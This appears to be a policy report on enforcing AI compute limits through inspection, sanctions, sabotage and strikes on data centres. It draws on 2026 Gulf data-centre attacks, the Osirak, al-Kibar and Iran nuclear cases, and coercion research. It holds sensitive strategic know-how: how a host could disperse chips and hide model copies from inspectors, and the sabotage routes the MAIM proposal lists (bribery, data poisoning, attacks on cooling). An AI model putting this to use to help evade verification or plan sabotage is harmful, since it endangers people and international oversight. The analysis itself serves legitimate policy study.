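Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, responded to the strikes by saying that bombs could not destroy Iranian knowledge because it was not kept in concrete. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* quotes him calling professors and elites the true fortress. He would have said this whatever the damage, but he has a point that people hold the knowledge.

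### Investors after the attacks

The attacks did not drive investors out of the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had generally continued, although insurance had become much more expensive. Some projects were late, partly because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. ABNA's claim that the war had completely halted OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi does not fit this account. But a consultant who in January had rated the Middle East among the strongest data-centre markets now advised waiting to see what happened.

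The UAE is considering splitting its five-gigawatt campus across several sites and putting some of it underground or behind blast-resistant walls. The owner of an unauthorised facility could do the same, which would make it harder to inspect or bomb.

Iran has kept up its threats. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported on 30 November that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had threatened American-linked data centres in the region if the United States attacked again.

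### How far the 2026 evidence carries over

All of these attacks were acts of war, not attempts to enforce a limit on AI. Iranian state media said the data centres were legitimate targets because the American military used AI systems hosted on Amazon's servers.

The strikes show that drones can close a large data centre for more than six months, and that fire, water and loss of power can add greatly to the damage from the explosion. They also show that spare capacity in neighbouring buildings doesn't help much when an enemy attacks several of them.

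Amazon's experience is a poor guide to how fast a determined host would recover. Amazon could tell its customers to move to its data centres elsewhere, and it had little reason to send engineers and expensive equipment back under fire. A government that had staked its security on a training run might move the surviving chips to another building within weeks. Losing customers' data would not trouble such a government as long as it had a copy of its model.

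No public record shows what happened to any AI chips in these buildings or whether a strike stopped a large training run. The best evidence of what a government does after losing a facility it values highly comes from nuclear programmes.

### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, wrecking it before it could start. France had been building the reactor but never rebuilt it. Supporters of the raid often cite it as proof that bombing can stop a weapons programme.

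The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disagrees in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work was drifting, with no firm decision to build a bomb, and the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium in secret because French technicians and international inspectors would be present. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start a covert weapons programme, and he released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. Its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 over the decade, according to former Iraqi scientists. It enriched uranium, which was slower and harder than making plutonium in a reactor but easier to hide.

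Braut-Hegghammer describes the raid's effects as mixed. Iraq had to take a harder route and ran the programme inefficiently, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb. The raid also left intact the highly enriched uranium that France had delivered as fuel. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from this uranium and from Soviet reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

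Defenders of the raid reply that ten years without a bomb is a success. They argue that if Osirak had started on time, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, and other countries might not have dared to drive it out. Using captured Iraqi records, Hal Brands and David Palkki find in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that Saddam was already thinking before the raid about how nuclear weapons would help him fight Israel. This supports part of the defenders' case, because it means the raid could not have created his wish for a bomb, even if it turned that wish into an organised programme.

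The dispute is about what would have happened without the raid, so it can't be settled from archives. To get plutonium from Osirak, Iraq would have had to deceive the French and the inspectors for years or expel them, and if it had expelled them, France would probably have stopped supplying fuel. Iraq was therefore unlikely to get a bomb quickly from the reactor. The raid permanently closed this route, but it also left other governments knowing much less about the programme that followed.

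### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. American officials said the following April that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and similar to the one at Yongbyon. They were confident that it was a reactor but less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

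Syria cleared the ruins within weeks and put up another building on the site. It let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit once, in 2008, and they found traces of processed uranium. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Syria never rebuilt it. A civil war began in 2011, and Islamic State later captured the area.

The strike on Syria's reactor is the clearest case of a strike that ended a project. Syria had one reactor, depended on a foreign supplier for its design, and had no large nuclear establishment that could try another route. It also had little chance of rebuilding in secret with Israeli and American intelligence watching. The civil war makes it impossible to know whether Syria would have tried again after ten years, as Iraq did a few months after its own reactor was bombed.

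### The wider record

The American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann first studied attacks on nuclear facilities in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which examined pairs of states year by year from 1941 to 2000. It found that a government was more likely to attack another's nuclear facilities, or seriously consider it, if the two had already fought, if their foreign-policy interests diverged, or if the other government was highly autocratic.

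*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) assesses whether each past attack on a nuclear programme lengthened the time its target would have needed to build a bomb. An attack can do this directly, by destroying a plant the programme depends on, or indirectly, for instance by making foreign suppliers more cautious. Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that some attacks delayed the programme and others made little difference, and that the successes depended on conditions an attacker could not count on finding in Iran.

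Such judgements are difficult because each depends on a guess about how the programme would have progressed without interference. There are also few cases, most of them happened during wars, and Iraq was the target in several. The first study suggests that governments mostly attack their enemies, so there is almost no evidence of how a neutral country would react if someone bombed a data centre it had merely tolerated.

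Even six weeks of bombing by the world's strongest air forces left much of Iraq's nuclear programme intact in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study, the target list contained two nuclear sites when the air campaign began. UN inspectors later found more than twenty and dismantled what remained of the programme on the ground.

### When a strike bought time

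The attackers gained most when they hit a part of the programme that the target needed and could not easily replace, such as the heavy water from Vemork or the reactor at al-Kibar. Osirak fits this pattern only partly, because Iraq could not replace the reactor but could enrich uranium instead.

The attacker also had to know where everything important was, as Israel did in Syria. The coalition that attacked Iraq in 1991 lacked this knowledge, though it had far more aircraft. Finally, something had to stop the target from trying again, such as a supplier's refusal, continued attacks, inspectors on the ground or a war at home.

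The example site meets the first condition only if the host has no other large stock of chips and can't buy more. An embargo that includes every major chip maker could prevent new purchases, which would make a strike far more effective. But a patron with spare chips could undo most of the effect within months.

The second condition is harder to meet with computing than with reactors. Satellites can find a building that draws 28 megawatts, but not a portable drive with a copy of the model or 16 chips in an office. The acting state would need informants to learn whether such copies existed, and it should find out before bombing the one building where it knows the engineers work.

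Preventing a second attempt would take lasting outside monitoring, which a host is unlikely to accept from a government that has just bombed it. Iraq accepted inspectors in 1991 only after losing a war. If the host refuses, the acting state will have to rely on the same satellites, sales records and informants as before to detect a new site. Any new site will probably be smaller and better hidden, and the acting state may have to strike again.

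## Iran: negotiation, sanctions, sabotage and bombing applied to the same facilities

Iran's nuclear programme is the only case in which governments have tried nearly all of these options on the same facilities. We can compare the results using four measures: the amount and enrichment level of Iran's uranium, the number of centrifuges it had, its breakout time (how long it would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb), and what inspectors could see.

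Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, usually to between 3% and 5% for power stations and to about 90% for bombs. Most of the work comes early, when there is the most unwanted material to remove. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes roughly 70% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60% takes about 99%. A country with a stock at 60% therefore has a very short breakout time, which is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, although it would still have to build the bomb.

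### Exposure and suspension, 2002–2006

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz the following February. They found about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls meant for about 50,000.

Britain, France and Germany opened talks with Iran. In October 2003, six months after American troops took Baghdad, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit sites a government has not declared. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had also halted secret work on weapon design that autumn.

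But the Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment permanently, and in 2005 they rejected its proposal to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection and add more later. Iran resumed its nuclear work, and in February 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

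### Sanctions and Stuxnet, 2006–2013

The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, imposed sanctions that December and tightened them three times by 2010. Iran kept building, and by November 2009 it had installed about 8,700 centrifuges at Natanz, though it was running fewer than half of them. American, British and French leaders had revealed in September that Iran was also building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

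By then Stuxnet, a computer worm that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, was sabotaging the centrifuges at Natanz. It infected the controllers that regulate their motors, drove the rotors too fast and then slowed them almost to a standstill, while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Perhaps one in ten of these machines broke each year anyway, which may be why the staff did not suspect an attack.

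The number of centrifuges running fell from about 4,900 in May 2009 to about 3,800 in January 2010, and was back to about 4,800 by that November. Even so, Iran's total output of low-enriched uranium rose from about 1,200 kg to about 2,100 kg in the year to October 2010. Officials in the Obama administration believed the worm had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. The production figures suggest a shorter delay, unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. Outsiders can estimate the damage only because inspectors kept counting centrifuges at Natanz throughout the attack.

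In 2012 the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Iran's oil exports and banks. Oil exports fell by about half and the economy shrank, but by late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and some uranium enriched to 20%. The US government estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months.

### The 2015 deal

Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013 after he promised to get sanctions lifted. American and Iranian officials were already meeting secretly in Oman, and Washington had come to accept that Iran would keep some enrichment. An interim agreement froze most of the programme that November. Iran reached the full deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The European Union also took part.

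The American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year, to give them enough warning, and used that target to work out what Iran could keep. For ten years, Iran could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, to enrich uranium. For fifteen years, it could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of uranium gas (about 200 kg of uranium). Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia and took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service.

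Inspectors could again apply the Additional Protocol. They also monitored the uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain to cheat at a secret plant. If Iran refused a visit to a suspicious site, the dispute could last at most 24 days. An eight-member commission could settle it with five votes, so the United States and the Europeans together could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

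The deal protected UN sanctions from vetoes in a similar way. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Diplomats called this snapback. Iran's friends therefore could not protect it by blocking a decision, whereas either member of the Executive Council in MIRI's draft could protect a host that way.

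The IAEA regularly reported from 2016 that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Critics objected that the limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles.

### Withdrawal and expansion, 2018–2025

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran stayed within the limits on its uranium for almost fourteen months, then exceeded them in July 2019.

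Sabotage also resumed. A fire wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, and in November assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist Western governments regarded as the former head of the weapons programme. Iran's parliament responded with a law that ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20% and restrict inspections. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. An explosion cut the power at Natanz that April, and within days Iran began enriching to 60%. It may have wanted leverage in talks that had just started in Vienna, but Iranian officials described the step as a response to the attack.

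The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times what the deal had allowed. That included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran had around 20,000 centrifuges installed, many of them several times as productive as those it had used in 2015. American officials put its breakout time at about a week.

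Inspectors were still making almost daily visits before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA had said before the war that it had no indication of a systematic programme to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several places. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. On 22 June American aircraft dropped fourteen of the world's largest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and missiles hit Isfahan.

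Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that they had set it back by a few months, and the Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the strikes "devastating" in a radio interview that CNA quotes. He thought they had considerably delayed Iran's ability to get a bomb, but added that a country with Iran's knowledge could rebuild.

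The bombing also stopped an inspection. Iran had just told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were to visit it on the day the attacks began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports the agency's "increasing concern" about this plant, which no inspector has seen. In June 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location.

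By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later regained some access. JNS's *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff over enriched uranium cannot go on indefinitely* reports that Grossi said in January 2026 that his staff had inspected all 13 declared facilities that the strikes had not hit. Iran did not let them into the bombed facilities.

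### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback at the end of August 2025, weeks before their power to do so expired. They had offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September Iran and Grossi signed an agreement in Cairo on how to inspect all the declared facilities, including the damaged ones. The threat of sanctions had therefore produced a promise of access, but the Europeans did not think this was enough.

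The sanctions and the Security Council's old ban on enrichment returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, when the board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium.

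Snapback worked legally, since no veto could stop it, but none of the four measurements improved. American sanctions already covered most of what the UN sanctions did, so restoring the UN sanctions probably added little to Iran's losses. It also left the Europeans with much less to threaten.

### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspection. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran's retaliation included the drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Over the following weeks, strikes damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz, wrecked the heavy-water plant near Arak and hit a structure about 350 metres from the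 reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on a peace agreement. Under a final deal Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium on its own territory with the IAEA watching, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). This came closer to settling what would happen to the uranium than anything since the strikes, but Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. The United States suspended the blockade on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July, according to Эксперт's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*.

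On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The board had put this off since June 2025 to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral. FDD, a Washington research group that favours pressure on Iran, does not expect them to support new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

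The war had not ended by early December. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the blockade continued, that Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, and that Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense". He planned to decide on further action in the new year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

### Access, uranium and treaty membership in late 2026

In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA states that it cannot verify the size or location of Iran's uranium stock, or whether Iran is enriching. It also cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared material out of weapons work, though it does not claim that Iran has diverted any.

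Since the war began in February, inspectors have entered only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power station. They learn little there about a possible bomb, because the station uses Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%. Iran told the IAEA that monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear work. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's other conditions. Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

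Most of the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the bombing. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that both the IAEA and Western governments held this view in early 2026. Asia Today's *IAEA, 이스파한에 고농축 우라늄 있을 것* quotes Grossi in March as saying that about 200 kg had been in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, but he had seen nothing to suggest that anyone had removed the uranium. In October he told the Security Council that there was no sign of repairs at the bombed sites. RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) adds his warning that satellites cannot replace inspectors.

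Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has not given the three months' notice that withdrawal requires. During the fighting in the spring, members of its parliament introduced a bill to leave, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Members introduced a second bill after the September referral, and it was waiting for the Speaker's approval when Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reported on it. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) shows that leaving was still only a demand in mid-November. Iran may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving, because it can repeat the threat.

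### What the measurements support

Figures before 2025 in this table are approximate.

| Date | Enriched uranium | Centrifuges | Breakout time | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2003 | almost none | 160 | years | first visits to the exposed sites |
| Late 2010, after Stuxnet | 2,100 kg, a little at 20% | 4,800 running | a year | declared sites |
| Late 2013, after oil sanctions | 5,000 kg, some at 20% | 19,000 installed, 10,000 running | 2–3 months | declared sites |
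| 2016 to mid-2019, under the deal | at most 200 kg at 3.67% | 5,060 enriching | a year | declared sites, workshops, and undeclared sites on request |
| June 2025, before the strikes | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% | 20,000 installed | a week | declared sites, but not workshops |
| November 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | Bushehr only |

Supporters of sanctions argue that economic pressure and the threat of force produced the 2015 deal. The timing fits, because Iran negotiated seriously after its oil income had collapsed and while Israel was openly threatening to bomb it. But Iran's enrichment programme kept expanding until the interim agreement. Iran accepted limits only after Washington had dropped its demand for no enrichment at all, and it kept more centrifuges than it had proposed for a first stage in 2005. Sanctions probably made Iran more willing to bargain, but they didn't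 make it give up enrichment. After 2018 the United States imposed even harsher sanctions without an offer that Iran would accept. Iran's uranium stock grew well beyond its level before the deal, and so did its capacity to enrich, because many of its newer centrifuges were several times as productive as the old ones.

The table best supports the view that the deal worked until the United States abandoned it. All four measurements improved together only under the deal, and they stayed that way for more than three years. Critics are right that this would not have lasted indefinitely, because the limit on centrifuges was due to lapse after ten years, though the deal's defenders can answer that the limit would still have been in force in June 2025. The IAEA's later questions about undeclared material also show that Iran had not told inspectors everything, although those questions mostly concerned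 work from before 2004.

Iran's known enrichment plants have stopped, Iranian officials say the country is no longer enriching, and nobody has seen repairs. This is good evidence that the bombing caused a delay at those plants, but much weaker evidence that it lengthened breakout time, because 60% uranium needs so little further enrichment. By a rough calculation, 170 of Iran's better centrifuges, which would fit in a modest building, could turn part of the surviving stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a month. Inspectors have not seen the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, so they don't know how many spare machines Iran has.

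The strikes arguably left outsiders without the knowledge needed to judge any delay to Iran's nuclear programme. In early June 2025 they knew the size of Iran's enriched uranium stock almost to the kilogram, and seventeen months later they were relying on pictures of a tunnel entrance. The strikes may still have caused a delay, because bombs can wreck a plant and also make the remaining danger impossible to measure. Defenders of the strikes can reply that access had been shrinking since 2021 and that a breakout time of a week left no room for waiting. This is a serious reply, but detecting a breakout in time to stop it depended on the inspections that the strikes ended.

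Iran also responded to outside pressure most often by cutting inspectors' access, as it did after the referral of 2006, the assassination of 2020, the strikes of 2025 and the board's resolution that November. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, gave the official Iranian explanation, that the attacks had caused the situation. This explanation leaves out Iran's earlier restrictions, but a host that can't retaliate militarily or economically can always refuse to let inspectors in.

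### Chips instead of centrifuges

Iran made its own centrifuges, so sanctions could slow the supply but not end it, and within months its workshops had replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke. The owner of 20,000 AI chips cannot make replacements, so under a complete chip embargo sabotage and bombing should do more lasting damage than they did at Natanz.

A trained AI model is harder to control than enriched uranium. Iran's 60% uranium is a single stock of metal and gas, and inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg before the war. If Iran dilutes it, they can weigh what is left and check whether any is missing. An agreement like the memorandum of June 2026 could remove a host's chips and stop further training, but inspectors would have no similar way to check whether the host had kept a copy of its model. A finished model is also ready to use, whereas Iran would still have to turn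 its uranium into a weapon.

Iran's opponents had years to try the options one by one. Nearly thirteen years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the 2015 deal, and the last twenty months of negotiation would give the example site enough time for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Even the deal's 24-day limit on access disputes would give the site time for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, seventeen times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Inspectors would have to get in faster, or the host would have to switch the chips off during the dispute.

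The deal's method of setting limits to give a chosen warning time could still be useful. If governments wanted a year's warning before anyone completed a run of 10^26 FLOP, they could let a country keep about 8,000 H100-equivalents outside close supervision. That is far more than the sixteen in MIRI's draft, which aims to stop much smaller runs. The limit would need constant revision, because training methods improve. If they improved threefold in a year, a limit of 8,000 chips would give only about four months' warning, whereas a centrifuge of a given type still takes as long to enrich a kilogram of uranium as it did in 2015.

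A strike on a data centre that inspectors had never entered could lead the host to end monitoring at any other data centres it had declared and opened to them, although no monitoring would be lost at the struck site itself. Iran responded to the attacks of June 2025 by suspending cooperation at all its nuclear facilities, including the thirteen that had not been bombed.

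## How a dispute escalates, and how the options compare

How far a dispute over a data centre escalates depends largely on why the host state refuses to close it. States often refuse such demands even under threat of force, although both sides lose something by fighting that they could keep by making a deal. Iran's leaders, for example, knew that the United States could bomb their enrichment plants, but they kept enriching uranium until it did.

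### Why hosts refuse

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why sensible governments ever fight. Suppose the acting state and the host dispute something worth 100. The acting state would win a fight six times in ten, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, the acting state can then expect 50 from a fight (60 minus 10) and the host 30 (40 minus 10). Both would do better with any deal that gives the acting state between 50 and 70 and the host the rest.

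Governments may miss such a deal because each knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and gains by exaggerating them. An acting state that would never bomb a data centre has a reason to hint that it would. The host knows this, so it may dismiss a sincere threat. The host also has a reason to claim that it has thousands of spare chips hidden elsewhere when it has none.

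Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem. A deal that both sides would like can fail because one of them would later have good reason to break it. Suppose the host will finish a powerful model next year, and the acting state's chance of winning a fight will then fall from 60% to 20%. A fight next year would be worth only 10 to the acting state, so the host could reopen the deal and leave it with little more than that. The host may sincerely promise not to, but nobody can hold it to the promise. A fight now is worth 50 to the acting state, so it would rather fight now. This assumes that a fight now would settle the matter for good, which bombing a data centre probably wouldn't. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it.

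The host also has a commitment problem, because giving up the chips would weaken it in the next dispute. Fearon illustrates this problem with strategic territory. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded several islands, some land near Leningrad and a naval base from Finland. The islands were worth little, but they would have made a later invasion easier, and the Finns fought rather than give them up. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year.

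A host may also expect punishment even if it obeys. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. The acting state has to convince the host that it will strike if the host refuses and that it won't if the host complies, but making the threat more believable tends to make the promise less believable. Troops on the border make an attack look likely whatever the host does. A law that imposes sanctions automatically is a convincing threat, but a president can't promise on his own to repeal it. Pauly finds that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and examines the dilemma in efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The clearest case was Iraq, where American officials said that sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

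Threats can also make a host state more determined to resist. *Coercion and Provocation* reports strong evidence of this from survey experiments, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation explain it. Leaders might be more cautious than survey respondents, who risk nothing by their answers, but leaders are accountable to people who feel this way.

### The record of military threats

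*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target fully complied in 87 of them (41%). Sechser counts only what the target gave up voluntarily, so the threat against Iraq over Kuwait is classed as a failure, even though the United States and its allies got what they had demanded when they expelled Iraq in 1991. Most of the demands concerned territory, but the data also cover demands to change a policy, such as admitting weapons inspectors.

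| The threatening state | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| spent less | 47 | 60% |
| had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| moved troops or held manoeuvres | 162 | 50% |
| did not | 48 | 12.5% |

Weak states may do better because they threaten only when they are confident of success, while strong states can risk threatening stubborn opponents. The figures don't correct for this. Sechser also notes that a study by Beardsley and Asal found that states with a nuclear advantage win crises more often, which seems to contradict his figures. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, and expect compellence to work better when one side could do far more nuclear damage than the other.

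In an earlier article, *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) proposed an explanation for why strong states' demands fail. A target that gives in shows that it will yield to pressure, and this matters more if the state making the demand is strong enough to make another. The strong state could compensate the target for this risk by paying it or by asking for less, but it often underestimates how much the target fears for its reputation and so offers too little. A small country that asks its neighbour to close a data centre probably couldn't enforce further demands, whereas a superpower could next demand access to the host's laboratories, ports or army bases.

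On this argument, an acting state does better if it demands only what it needs. Powell (2006) describes the general trade-off, in which a government that offers more is more likely to reach agreement but keeps less. Demanding that the host switch off 20,000 specific chips and let inspectors watch them would leave it with much more than demanding that it end all AI research, and might be enough.

The table shows a large difference between threats with and without troop movements, but the troops may not be the cause. Governments presumably move troops when they care most about the outcome, and the target might have noticed that determination anyway. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, which covers American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970 using more than 124,000 archival documents, disputes the theory that costly signals make threats succeed. Troop movements are easy to arrange,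 but the host of a data centre can see from them when to copy its model.

### How the host may reply

A host that receives a demand can concede, stall, disperse its chips and copies of its model, retaliate, or ask a patron for help. It can also combine these, for instance by negotiating while secretly moving equipment out of the facility. The table shows the form each response would likely take for each of the three kinds of host.

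| Reply | Dependent ally | Non-aligned state | Nuclear-armed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | likely if the talks are private and it gets something in return | possible for a good price and a believable promise of no further demands | mainly if the acting state accepts equal limits |
| Stall | asks for studies, time, or the same rights as its neighbours | denies the charge, then disputes the terms of a visit | refuses consent on the Executive Council |
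| Disperse | risky, because it could lose its protector if caught | attractive once it expects a strike | easy, given a large territory and many chips |
| Retaliate | reduces cooperation on trade, bases or votes | ends inspections, or attacks the acting state's companies abroad | attacks similar sites in the acting state, or threatens worse |
| Call in a patron | the acting state is usually its patron already | asks for chips, a veto or air defences | needs none, but may seek diplomatic support |

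An ally's dispute with its protector seldom turns violent. South Korea and Taiwan both gave way over their nuclear weapons programmes without a fight, but continued related work afterwards. The acting state should therefore expect an ally to concede less than it says, and should keep checking whether it complies.

A non-aligned host has more ways to turn a dispute into a crisis. Suppose it denies everything and asks for evidence. Training continues at the site while the two governments argue, so the acting state loses patience and sabotages the cooling system. The host discovers the sabotage and sends copies of the model and some of the chips elsewhere, so the acting state can no longer find everything in one building. The host also invites its patron's engineers to help with repairs. An air strike might now kill the patron's citizens, which would give a much stronger state its own reason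 to retaliate.

The acting state might prevent much of this by talking to the patron at the start, as Washington did when it sounded out France before confronting South Korea. The patron could offer the host a promise of safety that the host wouldn't believe from the acting state. But the patron could also warn the host, so this works best if the patron also fears what the site might produce.

The acting state starts with little leverage against a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon argues that even AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike (in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A nuclear state can therefore respond to a threat to something it considers vital by raising the risk of nuclear war, or by using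 a few nuclear weapons. This also weakens the case for attacking a rival's data centres, because the rival couldn't safely use the resulting AI to conquer anyone.

The rival could stop short of that and retaliate in kind. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, notes that a government losing the race might welcome an exchange in which each side damages the other's AI industry. He therefore thinks that deterring an attack on AI facilities would take a threat of greater harm than retaliation in kind. A host with one site of 20,000 chips, for example, would probably gain from such an exchange with a country whose companies run far larger sites.

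Mueller accepts the evidence that wars don't start by accident. Leaders choose each step, and they can usually see that a major war would be terrible. He worries more about smaller actions, because sabotage seems to require few resources and be easy to deny, and a small conflict can grow. He advises governments to avoid secret attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and retaliation.

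### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the threat of sabotage to keep rivals from starting dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models.

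Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that one that lost control of it would endanger them too. Rivals would therefore act before the project was finished. They could bribe staff, corrupt the training data, attack the cooling system or, if all else failed, fire missiles. The builder could bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could still get in. Because every government can expect others to disable its project, none has much reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this deterrence already exists between the main AI powers and needs no treaty.

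They do propose measures to make it safer:

- Governments should make clear which steps they would take and in what order, from spying through secret sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks and wider hostilities.
- They should improve their cyber weapons so that they don't need missiles.
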